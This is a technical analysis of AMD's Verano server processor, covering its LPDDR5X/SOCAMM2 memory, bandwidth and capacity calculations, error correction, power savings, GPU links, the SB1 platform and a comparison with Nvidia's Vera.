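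ServerNews gives sizes of 32 bytes for the probe responses and 25 bytes for the writes. The 25 is probably a mistake, because engineers almost always choose powers of two for these paths. AMD's processors move data in 64-byte cache lines, which divide evenly into 32-byte transfers but not into 25-byte ones. ServerNews also doesn't state whether the sizes apply to each clock cycle, so they aren't enough to calculate a bandwidth.

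The reported benefits are more ports, more bandwidth for each core complex (a group of cores that share L3 cache) and more sharing of resources. The extra ports may be related to the two missing core chiplets. If AMD gives each working chiplet more ports on the I/O die, the die may have room for fewer chiplets. This is only a guess, but it would explain why Verano has both a changed data path and fewer chiplets.

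AMD joins the dies with a technology called EFB, which most likely stands for "elevated fanout bridge". AMD has used the abbreviation this way since 2021 for the technology that connects each GPU die to its memory in the Instinct MI200 series. ServerNews instead spells it out as "Efficient Fabric Bridge".

An elevated fanout bridge is a small piece of silicon under the edges of two neighbouring dies, with very fine wiring that connects them. It is called "elevated" because it sits on top of the package's base, whereas Intel's comparable technology puts the bridge in a cavity in the base. Up to the fifth generation, EPYC processors sent data between dies through wires in the base itself. Those wires are longer and much thicker, so fewer fit, and each has to carry data at high speed. A bridge has room for many more wires, so each can run more slowly, over a shorter distance, and use less energy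 per bit.

ServerNews says the bridge is meant to improve energy efficiency but gives no number. Everything the cores read from memory has to cross between dies. At the full 0.8 TB/s, that is 6.4 trillion bits per second, so every picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) that AMD saves per bit would reduce Verano's power by 6.4 watts.

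## The memory: 24 channels of LPDDR5X

Verano has 24 memory channels to Venice's 16, but they are narrower and slower, and its maximum bandwidth is half that of the fastest Venice. A StorageReview table could easily make Verano's memory look like an improvement, because it lists "up to 1.6TB/s" for Venice's 16 channels but no bandwidth for Verano's 24.

ServerNews gives the main figures. The memory is LPDDR5X at up to 8,533 MT/s, and AMD states up to 0.8 TB/s and 1.5 TB per socket, which here means per processor. ServerNews doesn't give the width of a channel, but the bandwidth leaves only one plausible value. These are the totals for channels of 2, 4 and 8 bytes:

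24 × 2 × 8.533 = 410 GB/s

24 × 4 × 8.533 = 819 GB/s

24 × 8 × 8.533 = 1,638 GB/s

Only a channel width of 4 bytes fits AMD's figure. Assuming that Verano's channels are as wide as DDR5 channels wrongly gives a bandwidth that happens to equal Venice's maximum.

For Venice, AMD gives a theoretical maximum of 1,638.4 GB/s:

16 × 8 × 12.8 = 1,638 GB/s

Venice reaches this only with MRDIMMs, which read from two groups of memory chips at once and merge the results into one faster stream. With ordinary RDIMMs, memory speed is limited to 8,000 MT/s, according to Tom's Hardware, and the bandwidth falls to 1,024 GB/s. Verano therefore has half the bandwidth of a Venice with MRDIMMs and 80% of the bandwidth of a Venice with RDIMMs.

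The number 24 also depends on AMD counting every 32 bits as a channel, which makes Verano's memory connection 24 × 32 = 768 bits wide in total. The LPDDR5 standard defines a channel as 16 bits, which would give Verano 48 channels. It would have 12 if counted in 64-bit DDR5 channels. Micron (2026), one of the three big memory manufacturers, writes that its 256 GB modules provide 2 TB for an "8-channel" processor, so it counts each 128-bit module as one channel, which would give Verano six. Total width and transfer rate are therefore safer to compare than channel counts.

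TecStudio describes Verano's LPDDR5X memory as high-bandwidth, but HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is a different product, which sits next to the GPU inside its package and supplies it with data at very high speed. LPDDR5X makes the CPU's own memory more efficient and, as 박 explains, doesn't replace HBM.

### Bandwidth per core

All cores share the memory, so the two versions of Verano, with 72 and 192 cores, have very different amounts of bandwidth per core.

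| Processor | Cores | Maximum bandwidth | Bandwidth per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verano, Zen 6 | 72 | 819 GB/s | 11.4 GB/s |
| Verano, Zen 6C | 192 | 819 GB/s | 4.3 GB/s |
| High-frequency Venice, MRDIMMs | 96 | 1,638 GB/s | 17.1 GB/s |
| High-frequency Venice, RDIMMs | 96 | 1,024 GB/s | 10.7 GB/s |
| Largest Venice, MRDIMMs | 256 | 1,638 GB/s | 6.4 GB/s |
| Largest Venice, RDIMMs | 256 | 1,024 GB/s | 4.0 GB/s |

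Venice has clearly more bandwidth per core than Verano when it uses MRDIMMs. With RDIMMs it has slightly less than the comparable Verano in both cases, because more cores share its bandwidth. A buyer who doesn't want to pay for MRDIMMs therefore loses no bandwidth per core by choosing Verano.

In the dense version, 4.3 GB/s is about one byte per clock cycle when a core runs at its top speed of 4.1 GHz. If all 192 cores read constantly, each receives a new 64-byte cache line about every 60 cycles. A core in the fast version receives one about every 30 cycles.

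### The memory controllers

A memory controller turns the cores' requests into commands for the memory chips. In Venice, the controllers are part of the two I/O dies, according to Club386's *AMD just unveiled a 256-core Zen 6 CPU, with eight CCDs*. ServerNews reports that each I/O die in Verano connects to two six-channel controllers, for a total of four controllers and 24 channels.

The abbreviation "MCD" is the best evidence that these controllers are separate dies. AMD used it in 2022 for its Radeon RX 7000 graphics chips, where it stands for "memory cache die", a small chiplet with a memory interface and some cache. ServerNews also describes the controllers as connected to the I/O die and doesn't name them in its list of the die's contents.

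But ServerNews calls them controllers, not dies, and a block diagram can show a controller as a separate box even when it shares a die with the components around it. They are more likely to be separate dies, but only a photograph of the package without its lid or a clear statement from AMD would settle the question.

With separate dies, data from memory would cross from the controller to the I/O die and then to the core chiplet, whereas Venice needs only the second crossing. The extra crossing would add some delay and use some power. But AMD might have to replace only the controllers when it adopts the next type of memory.

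### From soldered chips to SOCAMM2

Server makers long avoided LPDDR because manufacturers normally solder it to the circuit board. Soldering keeps the wires short, which suits a phone, but Tom's Hardware notes that it complicates repairs, upgrades and hardware reuse. Large cloud companies expect to replace memory separately from the rest of a server. Nvidia accepted this drawback with Grace, its first server processor. AMD lists the two-processor version of Grace with up to 960 GB of LPDDR5X on the package, where it can't be replaced.

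SOCAMM2 (small outline compression attached memory module) puts the same kind of memory on a removable module. The module lies flat on the board, with pressure holding its contacts against those underneath, whereas an RDIMM stands upright in a slot that grips its edge. The AMD article *A Look Ahead* (2026), by vice-president Madhu Rangarajan, argues that the flat position improves airflow and allows simpler cold plates, the metal blocks that carry heat away in liquid-cooled servers.

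SOCAMM2 modules save less board space than Micron's figures suggest. Micron says a SOCAMM2 module has one third the "footprint" of an RDIMM, but according to a footnote, it is comparing the area of the modules themselves. A SOCAMM2 module measures 14 by 90 mm and an RDIMM about 133 by 31 mm. The RDIMM stands on its edge, so most of its area is height and doesn't take up board space. The main advantages of SOCAMM2 are that the module is much lower and that its data bus is as wide as those of two RDIMMs combined.

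SOCAMM2 is also an open standard. Rangarajan mentions earlier SOCAMM designs, which were proprietary and changed quickly. In October 2025, JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, announced that its SOCAMM2 standard, JESD328, was nearly complete, and by April 2026 AMD described it as recently approved. JEDEC planned for speeds of up to 9,600 MT/s "where platform signal integrity allows", meaning where the wiring is good enough. At that speed Verano would have 922 GB/s of bandwidth, 12.5% more than AMD states. AMD has not explained why it chose 8,533 MT/s, but the reason may be the wiring, the controllers or the supply of modules.

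Verano's width and its capacity both point to six modules. Micron gives the width of a SOCAMM2 module as 128 bits and the largest capacity as 256 GB:

768 bits ÷ 128 bits = 6 modules

6 × 256 GB = 1,536 GB, or about 1.5 TB

Samsung's *LPDDR efficiency in a modular server form factor* lists up to 153.6 GB/s per module, which supports the 128-bit width because it is exactly 16 bytes per transfer at 9,600 MT/s. At Verano's speed, a module provides 136.5 GB/s and six provide 819 GB/s. Samsung advertises its module as up to 2.6 times as fast as DDR5 server memory, but a factor of two comes from the module being twice as wide.

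A 128-bit module contains four of Verano's 32-bit channels, but each controller has six, enough for one and a half modules. Each I/O die would therefore serve three modules, and the middle one would have to split its channels between two controllers. This is possible because the channels work independently. If the controllers are separate dies, though, half of that module's wires would go to each die.

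AMD's 1.5 TB of memory requires the largest modules. Micron began sending samples of these to customers in March 2026. The smallest module it lists is 48 GB.

| Module size | Six modules | Per core, 72 cores | Per core, 192 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 GB | 288 GB | 4 GB | 1.5 GB |
| 128 GB | 768 GB | 10.7 GB | 4 GB |
| 192 GB | 1,152 GB | 16 GB | 6 GB |
| 256 GB | 1,536 GB | 21.3 GB | 8 GB |

Each of Micron's 256 GB modules carries four packages, and each package stacks 16 dies of 4 GB (32 gigabits) each, according to HotHardware's *Micron Unveils First-Ever 256GB LPDDR5X SOCAMM2 For Huge Memory Capacity Gains*. A full Verano would therefore need 384 memory dies.

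### How LPDDR5X saves power

Much of the saving comes from voltage. The energy needed to switch a wire between 0 and 1 rises roughly with the square of the voltage. DDR5 uses 1.1 volts throughout. LPDDR5X uses about 0.5 volts for the signals that carry data to and from the processor, so each switch takes about a fifth of the energy:

(0.5 ÷ 1.1)² = 0.21

The difference is much smaller inside the memory chips. Most of an LPDDR5X chip runs at about 1.05 volts, which saves about 9% by the same rule. The total saving therefore depends on how much of the memory's power goes into sending data and how much into storing it.

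LPDDR5X modules are also simpler. An RDIMM has an extra chip that relays commands from the processor, and an MRDIMM also has data buffers. These chips all consume power. LPDDR5X does without them, partly because its modules can sit close to the processor.

LPDDR also saves power when it is lightly used, as phones require. It can refresh only the part of the memory that holds useful data, and it can switch from full speed to a slower mode that uses less power (JEDEC, 2026). In March, JEDEC updated a standard so that systems can calculate how long the memory needs to recover after a switch. A GPU host with long quiet periods could benefit, but one that must respond to its GPUs at any moment might not be able to wait for the memory to return to full speed.

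AMD promised lower memory power in April 2026 without giving a figure. ServerNews reports a figure from November, with LPDDR5X consuming 30–40% less power than DDR5 RDIMMs or MRDIMMs at similar bandwidth. ServerNews doesn't give the module sizes, speeds or workload for the comparison, and it isn't clear whether the figure includes the memory controllers.

The module makers' claims sound much larger. Micron says SOCAMM2 uses one third of the power of equivalent RDIMMs. According to its footnote, Micron compared one 128 GB SOCAMM2 module with two 64 GB RDIMMs, a fair match in capacity and width. In an earlier release, Micron had compared the 128 GB module with two 128 GB RDIMMs, so the DDR5 side had twice the capacity.

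Samsung claims "more than 70% better power efficiency" than RDIMMs. This looks close to Micron's figure, but if efficiency means work per unit of energy, 70% more efficiency is a saving of only 41%:

1 ÷ 1.7 = 0.59

On that reading, Samsung and AMD nearly agree. AMD's figure of 30–40% is the lowest of the three claims, and AMD has less reason than a module maker to exaggerate because it also sells processors that use DDR5. That makes its figure the most sensible one to use until someone outside these companies measures a complete system.

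### The argument for LPDDR5X in a GPU host

AMD made its case in April 2026, in Rangarajan's article. The article already called Verano the "optimized host CPU" for future AMD GPUs, so AMD had that job in mind before the vaguer press release of May. With the figures AMD has given since, the argument runs as follows:

1. Power limits how much computing a rack of GPUs can do, so every watt saved elsewhere is valuable.
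2. LPDDR5X uses 30–40% less power than DDR5 at similar bandwidth.
3. A GPU host can do its job with 0.8 TB/s and 1.5 TB of memory.
4. The memory is reliable enough for this job, and server makers can repair it and buy it at an acceptable price.

AMD doesn't claim that this holds for servers in general. Rangarajan expects DDR memory to remain the standard for general-purpose computing "for years to come".

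### How much power a rack saves

Power is scarce, but the amount LPDDR5X saves is easy to overestimate. Twelve 128 GB RDIMMs would have the same capacity as a full Verano and almost the same bandwidth. If each uses 10 watts under load, a plausible figure for modules of this size, the total is 120 watts. A saving of 30–40% would then be 36 to 48 watts per processor.

A rack with 72 GPUs and one host for every four GPUs has 18 hosts, which together save 650 to 860 watts. The version of AMD's Helios rack that Schneider Electric helped to validate supports 246 kilowatts, so the saving is about 0.3% of the total. The largest data centre GPUs now draw more than 1,000 watts each, so the saving wouldn't power one more. With Micron's figure of two thirds instead of AMD's, the saving would be about 1,440 watts, or 0.6%.

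A 0.3% saving is nearly 0.9 megawatts in a 295-megawatt GPU cluster like the one at Microsoft's site for OpenAI, enough for three or four more racks. The real alternative to Verano is a high-frequency Venice with 16 MRDIMMs, which would use considerably more than 120 watts. But part of the difference comes from Verano having less memory and less bandwidth, and a Venice owner could also save power by installing fewer or slower modules.

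Memory takes a larger share of the power in a CPU-only rack than in a GPU rack. LPDDR5X's power savings may therefore matter more for the 192-core version in a CPU-only rack than for Verano as a GPU host, the role AMD designed it for. In a GPU rack, the low, flat modules and easier cooling could matter as much as the power savings.

### Whether 0.8 TB/s is enough

In AMD's test with an Nvidia B200 GPU, the PCIe link filled up long before the host's memory bandwidth did, which supports the idea that a host can manage with less memory bandwidth. Four GPUs could draw 512 GB/s over PCIe 6.0, or 63% of Verano's memory bandwidth, which would leave about 300 GB/s for the cores.

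Verano's GPU links weaken this defence. Four links of 16 lanes each at 112 Gb/s could carry up to 896 GB/s in each direction, slightly more than the memory can supply. If all four GPUs read from the host at once, the memory would become the bottleneck, and the cores would compete with the GPUs for bandwidth. Compared with the best Venice, Verano has a faster connection to the GPUs but slower memory.

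This matters only if the GPUs read from the host constantly. In many jobs they keep the model in their own HBM and receive only new inputs from the CPU, which uses a small fraction of the available bandwidth. The bandwidth is more likely to run short when a company uses the host's memory to extend the GPUs' own.

### Whether 1.5 TB is enough

Capacity is a more serious limit. AMD (2025) lists up to 6 TB of DDR5 for the previous EPYC generation, with two 256 GB modules on each of 12 channels. A Venice processor with one 256 GB module on each of its 16 channels would have 4 TB. Verano is limited to 1.5 TB unless module makers produce larger modules.

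A Micron test shows how this could affect a GPU host. When a language model processes a long text, it stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, to avoid recalculating them. A cache that is too large for the GPU can move to the host's memory. Micron tested Llama 3 70B with 16 users, each with a context of 500,000 tokens. It projects that the first token of an answer would appear after 0.12 seconds with 2 TB of LPDDR per CPU, and after 0.28 seconds with 1.5 TB.

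The slower result is for the same amount of memory as a full Verano has. But Micron sells memory, and it chose a demanding case. Based on the model's published dimensions, each token needs about 0.33 MB of cache at the precision Micron used, so the 16 users need about 2.6 TB in total. Eight users would need about 1.3 TB, and the extra half terabyte would probably make little difference. Verano has enough memory for many services, but those that keep many very long conversations ready could run slower.

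With the largest modules, the dense version has 8 GB of memory per core, or 4 GB for each of its 384 threads. Many agent sandboxes need less than that, but one that compiles a large program or runs a browser can need more. With sandboxes like these, an operator might run out of memory before running out of cores.

CXL, which attaches extra memory through the same kind of lanes as PCIe, could help. AMD's white paper lists CXL 3.1 for the 9006 series, and 박 reports that Samsung demonstrated a CXL memory expansion with AMD at the summit where Verano appeared, but ServerNews doesn't mention CXL for Verano. CXL memory is slower to reach and would occupy lanes that a GPU host may need for other devices.

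### Errors

Reliability is the objection AMD takes most seriously. Memory occasionally returns a wrong bit because of a worn-out cell, a bad connection or radiation. In a data centre with millions of memory chips, such errors happen all the time.

Server memory deals with this by storing extra bits that let the controller detect and correct errors, a method called error-correcting code (ECC). A typical DDR5 RDIMM has additional chips that store 8 extra bits for every 32 bits of data. With enough extra bits, the controller can rebuild the data even when a whole chip fails. DDR5 chips also correct some errors internally.

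Phones don't need this level of protection, and LPDDR5X doesn't provide it. Rangarajan writes that module makers are adding chips, software and controller features, but that even the improved modules will need more to match RDIMMs. For now, he sees LPDDR5X being used mainly where "software stacks are highly resilient", so a failure in one server does little harm.

Micron's 256 GB module appears to have no extra package for check bits, because its four 64 GB packages account for all of its capacity. A processor can still store check bits in ordinary memory, which leaves less capacity and bandwidth for data. Nvidia may do this in Grace, since AMD lists it with 960 GB of ECC memory, exactly 15/16 of 1,024 GB. If Verano used the same share for check bits, its capacity would fall from 1,536 GB to 1,440 GB and its bandwidth from 819 GB/s to at most 768 GB/s. AMD's figure of 1.5 TB matches the full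 capacity of the modules, so programs may have less than that available.

Whether a GPU host counts as resilient depends on the work. A service that answers users' questions can send a failed request to another server. A large training run is more fragile, because thousands of GPUs work in step and the failure of one host can stop them all. Operators save the run's state at intervals and restart from the last save, but losing 15 minutes on 10,000 GPUs still wastes 2,500 GPU-hours. An undetected error is worse, since software can't recover from it. So Rangarajan's condition fits running models better than training large ones, and AMD advertises GPU racks for both.

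LPDDR6, the next type of memory, should narrow the gap. In April 2026 JEDEC previewed an LPDDR6 roadmap for data centres that includes more flexible use of metadata, the extra bits that can hold error-correction codes. Wccftech's *JEDEC Previews LPDDR6 Memory With SOCAMM2 Modules & 512 GB Capacities* reports that JEDEC is also working on an LPDDR6 version of SOCAMM2. Verano's controllers are for LPDDR5X, so only a later processor could use these improvements.

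### Repairs

SOCAMM2 largely solves the repair problem of soldered memory. A technician can replace a single faulty module, whereas the failure of a soldered chip may force the operator to replace a board with an expensive processor on it. JEDEC's standard also includes a small chip on each module that identifies it and reports its condition, which should help technicians find the faulty one.

RDIMMs still have two practical advantages over SOCAMM2 modules. A technician can pull an RDIMM out of its slot from above, while a flat SOCAMM2 module may lie under a cold plate that has to come off first. A module failure also removes only a sixteenth of the memory and bandwidth in a Venice with 16 RDIMMs, compared with a sixth in a full Verano.

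### Price and supply

None of these companies has published a price for SOCAMM2 modules, so nobody can yet compare the cost of Verano's memory with that of DDR5. The electricity savings alone would justify paying $126 to $168 more, or roughly 10 cents for each gigabyte in a full Verano. This assumes a constant saving of 36 to 48 watts for five years, which is about 1,600 to 2,100 kilowatt-hours, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even a small premium on the modules would exceed this amount. To justify the premium, buyers would need to value the power far above its price, as they might in a data centre that can't get any more of it, or want the modules for their shape.

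Limited supply could raise the price further. AMD's *Navigating an Evolving Server Memory Market* already advises customers on how to avoid delays caused by "memory market constraints". Wccftech expected Verano to worsen the shortage of DRAM, which includes both DDR5 and LPDDR5X. Nvidia also uses SOCAMM2, and phone makers need LPDDR5X.

Micron, Samsung and SK hynix have all announced or demonstrated SOCAMM2 modules, according to AMD, so server makers won't depend on a single supplier. The supply of 256 GB modules is less certain, because Micron was the first to make them. A server maker that can't get enough could install 192 GB modules and keep the full bandwidth, but its Verano would have 1,152 GB of memory instead of the 1.5 TB on AMD's slides.

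## Links to GPUs, the SB1 platform and the comparison with Nvidia's Vera

Data in Verano's memory reaches a GPU over lanes, sets of wires that each carry one stream of bits in each direction. At each end of a lane, a SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) circuit converts between the wide, slower data paths inside a chip and a single fast stream. ServerNews counts 48 SerDes running at 64 gigabits per second in each of Verano's two I/O dies, which gives 96 lanes of PCIe 6.0. Each die also has eight running at 16 gigabits per second, the speed of PCIe 4.0, which would suit start-up drives and management chips.

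### What the lanes can carry

There are eight bits in a byte, so the raw rate of the PCIe 6.0 lanes is:

64 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 8 GB/s per lane

96 × 8 GB/s = 768 GB/s in each direction

This is 94% of Verano's maximum memory bandwidth of 819 GB/s, so GPUs and other devices could together read almost as fast as the memory can supply data. The usable rate is lower, at 708 GB/s, because PCIe 6.0 reserves 20 bytes of every 256-byte block for error correction and managing the link.

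Venice has more lanes than Verano, with StorageReview listing 128 for a single Venice on SP7, or 1,024 GB/s in each direction. With PCIe alone, Verano would therefore be a weaker host than Venice. But Verano's xGMI links can run at 112 gigabits per second (14 GB/s) per lane, 75% faster than PCIe 6.0. A GPU with 16 lanes would get 224 GB/s in each direction instead of 128 GB/s.

TweakTown describes Verano as having "112 Gbps CPU-to-GPU bandwidth", which reads like a total. But 112 Gbps in total would be 14 GB/s, about a ninth of what a 16-lane PCIe 6.0 link carries. StorageReview lists the figure as 112 GT/s, and GT/s is the unit for the speed of one lane.

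AMD's test with an Nvidia B200 allows a rough estimate of the gain from the faster lanes. AMD projected that doubling the link speed would raise output by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9, which implies that the GPU spends 89 to 95% of its time waiting for the link. Sixteen lanes at 112 gigabits a second provide a link 3.5 times as fast as PCIe 5.0, which would raise output by a factor of 2.7 to 3.1, from 61.7 tokens a second to between 170 and 190. This estimate is a projection based on AMD's own projection, for a job whose speed depends almost entirely on the link.

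### How many lanes run at 112 gigabits

Neither ServerNews nor TecStudio reports how many of the 96 lanes can reach the higher speed. The answer makes a large difference to the total:

| Lanes at 112 Gb/s | xGMI, each way | Remaining PCIe 6.0 lanes, each way | Total, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 GB/s | 768 GB/s | 768 GB/s |
| 32 | 448 GB/s | 512 GB/s | 960 GB/s |
| 64 | 896 GB/s | 256 GB/s | 1,152 GB/s |
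| 96 | 1,344 GB/s | 0 GB/s | 1,344 GB/s |

Verano most likely has 64 lanes for GPU links, or 16 for each of four GPUs. AMD's architecture overview of the previous generation lists up to four xGMI links per processor, at up to 32 gigabits per second. ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* describes a Helios compute tray, a flat server in AMD's own rack, with one Venice processor and four MI455X GPUs. Verano's layout would suit the same arrangement. Each I/O die has 48 fast lanes, enough for three 16-lane links, so each could connect to two GPUs and keep 16 lanes for other devices.

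Thirty-two lanes could be enough for everything else in the tray if most of the network cards connect to the GPUs without using the processor's lanes. AMD (2026) lists 43 TB/s of bandwidth between racks for Helios in its July keynote slides. If this counts both directions, it is about 300 GB/s each way for each of the 72 GPUs, or three 800-gigabit network cards. A tray with four GPUs would need 12 cards, and at 16 lanes each they would need 192 lanes, more than any EPYC 9006 processor has. Most of the cards must therefore connect to the GPUs by another route, and the host would need lanes only for storage and for the network that links the rack to the rest of the data centre.

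Signals at 112 gigabits also fade faster along a wire than signals at 64, so board designers have to keep the wires short, use better materials or replace part of the route with cable. This makes the higher speed easier to reach in a tray that AMD designs as a whole.

### Whether the CPU and GPUs share memory

Besides being fast, a link like xGMI can be coherent, which means that the hardware keeps all copies of the same data consistent. Over PCIe, a GPU can read the current version of data in the host's memory, but it can't safely keep that data in its own cache because it isn't notified when a CPU core changes the original. With a fully coherent link, both chips can cache each other's data, and a program can use one set of memory addresses for everything. Programmers then have less copying to manage, although the link's bandwidth still limits how fast data moves between the chips.

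AMD probably intends Verano and its GPUs to work this way. xGMI began as a link between processors, and AMD's overview describes it as an extension of the fabric that keeps data consistent inside a single processor. AMD has done this with GPUs before in Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where each custom EPYC processor shares coherent memory with four AMD GPUs over the same family of links. Verano's improved handling of probe responses would also help with this kind of traffic.

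Still, in covering the November slides, neither ServerNews nor TecStudio reports that AMD has promised coherent memory between Verano and its GPUs. The feature would be a selling point, so there is some reason to be cautious about assuming Verano has it.

### SB1 or SP8

Verano uses a platform called SB1, which AMD named on its November slides. Before that, Wccftech's *AMD Goes Bigger With EPYC Venice and Verano* had tied the chip to SP8, the smaller of Venice's two sockets, and Tom's Hardware did the same in July.

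The SB1 name came from the cooler manufacturer Dynatron. HardverFokusz.hu's *AMD Verano* (2026) reported on 5 October that the company had listed a cooler called the SB1-4U-ACTIVE for the new platform, and Shilov covered the socket three days later. But Wedelek named SP8 again on 12 October, most likely because the July information was still circulating.

Verano can't go into an SP8 server, if only because its memory is wired differently. SP8 has eight DDR5 channels, with 512 data wires to DDR5 module slots, while Verano needs 768 data wires to SOCAMM2 modules. AMD could have kept the outer dimensions of SP8 and assigned the contacts differently, as it did in 2017, when its first EPYC and Threadripper processors used sockets that were the same size but not interchangeable. In that case the SP8 reports would have been partly right, but Verano still wouldn't work in an SP8 board.

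Dynatron's product name suggests that it expects some air-cooled SB1 machines, though these could be test systems for developers rather than products for data centres. "4U" means a server four rack units high, about 178 mm, and an active cooler has its own fan. The trays in a rack like Helios are much flatter and use liquid cooling.

### What the 500-watt limit covers

TecStudio and ServerNews both report that SB1 allows up to 500 watts for "compute", but neither explains the term. It might mean only the core chiplets, which AMD calls "compute dies" on the same set of slides, in which case the I/O dies would draw power beyond the 500 watts. Or it might mean the whole processor, as opposed to the memory and other parts of the board.

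The second reading is more likely. AMD's standard measure for this generation, Default CPU Power, covers both the compute and I/O dies, and a platform limit that left out the I/O dies would make power supplies and coolers harder to design. The limit certainly doesn't include the GPUs, since a single large one draws over 1,000 watts.

The figure is also a ceiling for the platform, so AMD could sell Verano models that use much less.

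### Helios 500

AMD has disclosed little about Helios 500, the rack it mainly designed Verano for. In its July announcement, reproduced by StorageNewsletter, AMD says little about the MI500 GPUs except that they will have new compute, memory and interconnect technology. It doesn't say how many GPUs or processors the rack will have.

The current Helios has 72 GPUs and 18 Venice processors, or four GPUs per CPU. An unconfirmed report describes a larger MI500 system with the same ratio. TweakTown's *AMD Instinct MI500 UAL256 Mega Pod should scale up to 256 GPUs* relays a post by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which describes 256 GPUs and 64 Veranos across three racks. The two outer racks would hold 32 compute trays each, and the middle one would hold 18 switch trays. AMD may have dropped or renamed this design, and it may not be Helios 500. Still, four GPUs per CPU is the best assumption for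 now because both designs use that ratio.

The host link carries a small part of the data traffic in such a rack. AMD quotes 260 TB/s for the network that joins the GPUs in Helios, which is about 1.8 TB/s in each direction for each GPU. That is eight times what a GPU would get from Verano over 16 lanes at 112 gigabits. Each MI455X also reads its own memory at 23.3 TB/s, about 100 times as fast as that host link. Software for these racks therefore has to keep most data in the GPUs and exchange as little as possible with the host, though Verano's faster link shortens each exchange.

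### Whether "superchip" is the right word

An Nvidia "superchip" is a module with two or more large Nvidia chips, usually a CPU and one or two GPUs, that share one board and exchange data over a fast coherent link called NVLink-C2C. The Vera Rubin superchip, for instance, has one Vera CPU and two Rubin GPUs. Customers buy the module as a unit, and the CPU isn't in a socket.

In its headline, ServerNews describes Verano as a processor for AMD's superchips. According to the article, AMD's Rangarajan told The Register, a British technology news site, in November 2026 that Verano was a first step towards systems that resemble Nvidia's superchips in concept. He would not call Verano itself a competitor to Vera, but said that Verano and AMD's GPUs together compete with the combination of Vera and Rubin.

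Verano alone is not a superchip, because such a module also needs a GPU. Combined with MI500, it has a CPU-to-GPU link faster than standard PCIe, which is one condition for the name, and probably coherent memory, which is another. It is unknown whether AMD will put both chips on one module. Dynatron's separate cooler is weak evidence against this, since it implies that at least some Veranos will sit on their own board.

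AMD's current Instinct MI300A, which ServerNews mentions as earlier experience, is more tightly integrated than Nvidia's superchips. It combines CPU cores and GPU chiplets in a single package, where they share the same HBM. Data doesn't need to move between separate CPU and GPU memories, but customers can't change the ratio of CPU cores to GPUs or add memory modules. Verano is a separate chip from the GPUs, which lets customers do both, but the connection is slower.

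### Verano and Vera side by side

Vera, the successor to Grace, runs programs for Arm, the instruction set that most phones use, while Verano runs x86.

| | Verano | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 72 (Zen 6) or 192 (Zen 6C) | 88 |
| Threads | 144 or 384 | 176 |
| Memory | Up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X | Up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.8 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s |
| Link to GPUs | xGMI, 896 GB/s each way if 64 lanes run at 112 Gb/s | NVLink-C2C, 900 GB/s each way |
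| Power | Up to 500 W for compute | 450 W TDP |
| Use without GPUs | Not its purpose, according to Rangarajan | Yes |
| Availability | Second half of 2027 | Second half of 2026 |

Vera's core, thread and memory figures come from APH Networks' *AMD*, a repost of a PC Mag article. Its power figure comes from the footnotes to AMD's July announcement, and the bandwidth figures come from Nvidia. Nvidia's figure of 1.8 TB/s for the GPU link is the total for both directions.

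The power figures are the least safe to compare. Nvidia's quoted TDP for Grace included the memory. If Vera's 450 watts also include memory, which Verano's 500 watts do not, the gap between the processors alone is more than 50 watts.

Vera's higher memory bandwidth has two causes. ServerNews gives the speed of its memory as 9,600 MT/s, compared with 8,533 for Verano. The rest has to come from a wider connection:

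1,200 GB/s ÷ 9.6 billion transfers per second = 125 bytes, or about 1,024 bits

That is enough for eight SOCAMM2 modules, while Verano has room for six. So Vera can reach 1.5 TB with 192 GB modules, but Verano needs the scarcer 256 GB ones. With 256 GB modules, Vera could have 2 TB. A passage from The Next Platform, quoted in a reader comment on a Tom's Hardware article, lists 512 TB of memory for a rack of 256 Veras, which is 2 TB each.

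Rangarajan's argument is that buyers should compare whole systems, and Wedelek likewise names Vera Rubin as the competition. This is reasonable, since neither company's fast link connects to the other's GPUs. But it doesn't help Verano on paper. Nvidia pairs each Vera with two GPUs. If AMD keeps four GPUs to a host, the resources available to each GPU are:

| Per GPU | Verano with four GPUs | Vera with two GPUs |
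|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | 18 (Zen 6) or 48 (Zen 6C) | 44 |
| Host memory | 384 GB | 768 GB |
| Host memory bandwidth | 205 GB/s | About 600 GB/s |
| Link to the host, each way | 224 GB/s | 450 GB/s |

Each of Nvidia's GPUs would have twice the host memory, twice the link speed and three times the host memory bandwidth of AMD's. But AMD's arrangement needs half as many CPUs, which saves money and power, and its GPUs carry more memory, so they depend less on the host. According to AMD's July slides, Helios has 31 TB of HBM, 50% more than Vera Rubin. It is also 15% faster at FP4, a low-precision number format, and has the same bandwidth between GPUs. None of these measures depends on the CPU, so a rack can lead on them with a modest host. The host would matter mainly in jobs that overflow the GPUs' memory or need a lot of preparation.

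The main practical difference is that customers can use Vera in more ways. Nvidia sells it both in GPU systems and in CPU-only racks of 256 liquid-cooled Veras, as Tom's Hardware reported when the chip was entering full production. ServerNews cites storage servers and agent sandboxes as examples of uses without GPUs. Rangarajan describes Verano's only task as supplying GPUs with data on time, although AMD also lists it for nodes in Helion.

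Vera will also have been on sale for about a year when Verano arrives, and Nvidia should have a newer rack by then. TweakTown compared the reported 256-GPU system with Kyber, a future Nvidia design that would have 144 GPU packages. Helios 500 is more likely to compete with Kyber than with the Vera Rubin racks of 2026.

### AMD's performance claims against Vera

AMD has published several comparisons in which its processors beat Vera, and all of them concern Venice or Turin. According to APH Networks, the test site Phoronix had published results, with Nvidia's approval, in which Vera beat EPYC processors in several tests. AMD responded in June 2026 with the first of its comparisons, which used estimates for Venice because it had not yet launched that processor.

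The boldest estimate was for whole racks of CPUs. TweakTown's *AMD says its next-gen EPYC 'Venice' processor is over 3X faster* reports that AMD put a rack of 256-core Venices at 3.3 times the performance of a rack of Veras, and a rack of 192-core Turins at 2.37 times. A Venice rack would have over 36,000 cores and a Vera rack about 22,500. That is 1.6 times as many cores, so each Venice core would have to do about twice as much work as a Vera core:

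3.3 ÷ 1.6 = 2.1

In the same comparison, AMD estimates much smaller leads per core, at 27% for the 64-core Venice and 11% for the 96-core one. The 256-core model has slower Zen 6C cores and less power per core, so its lead should be smaller still. The two sets of estimates are inconsistent unless AMD used different tests or assumptions for the rack figure.

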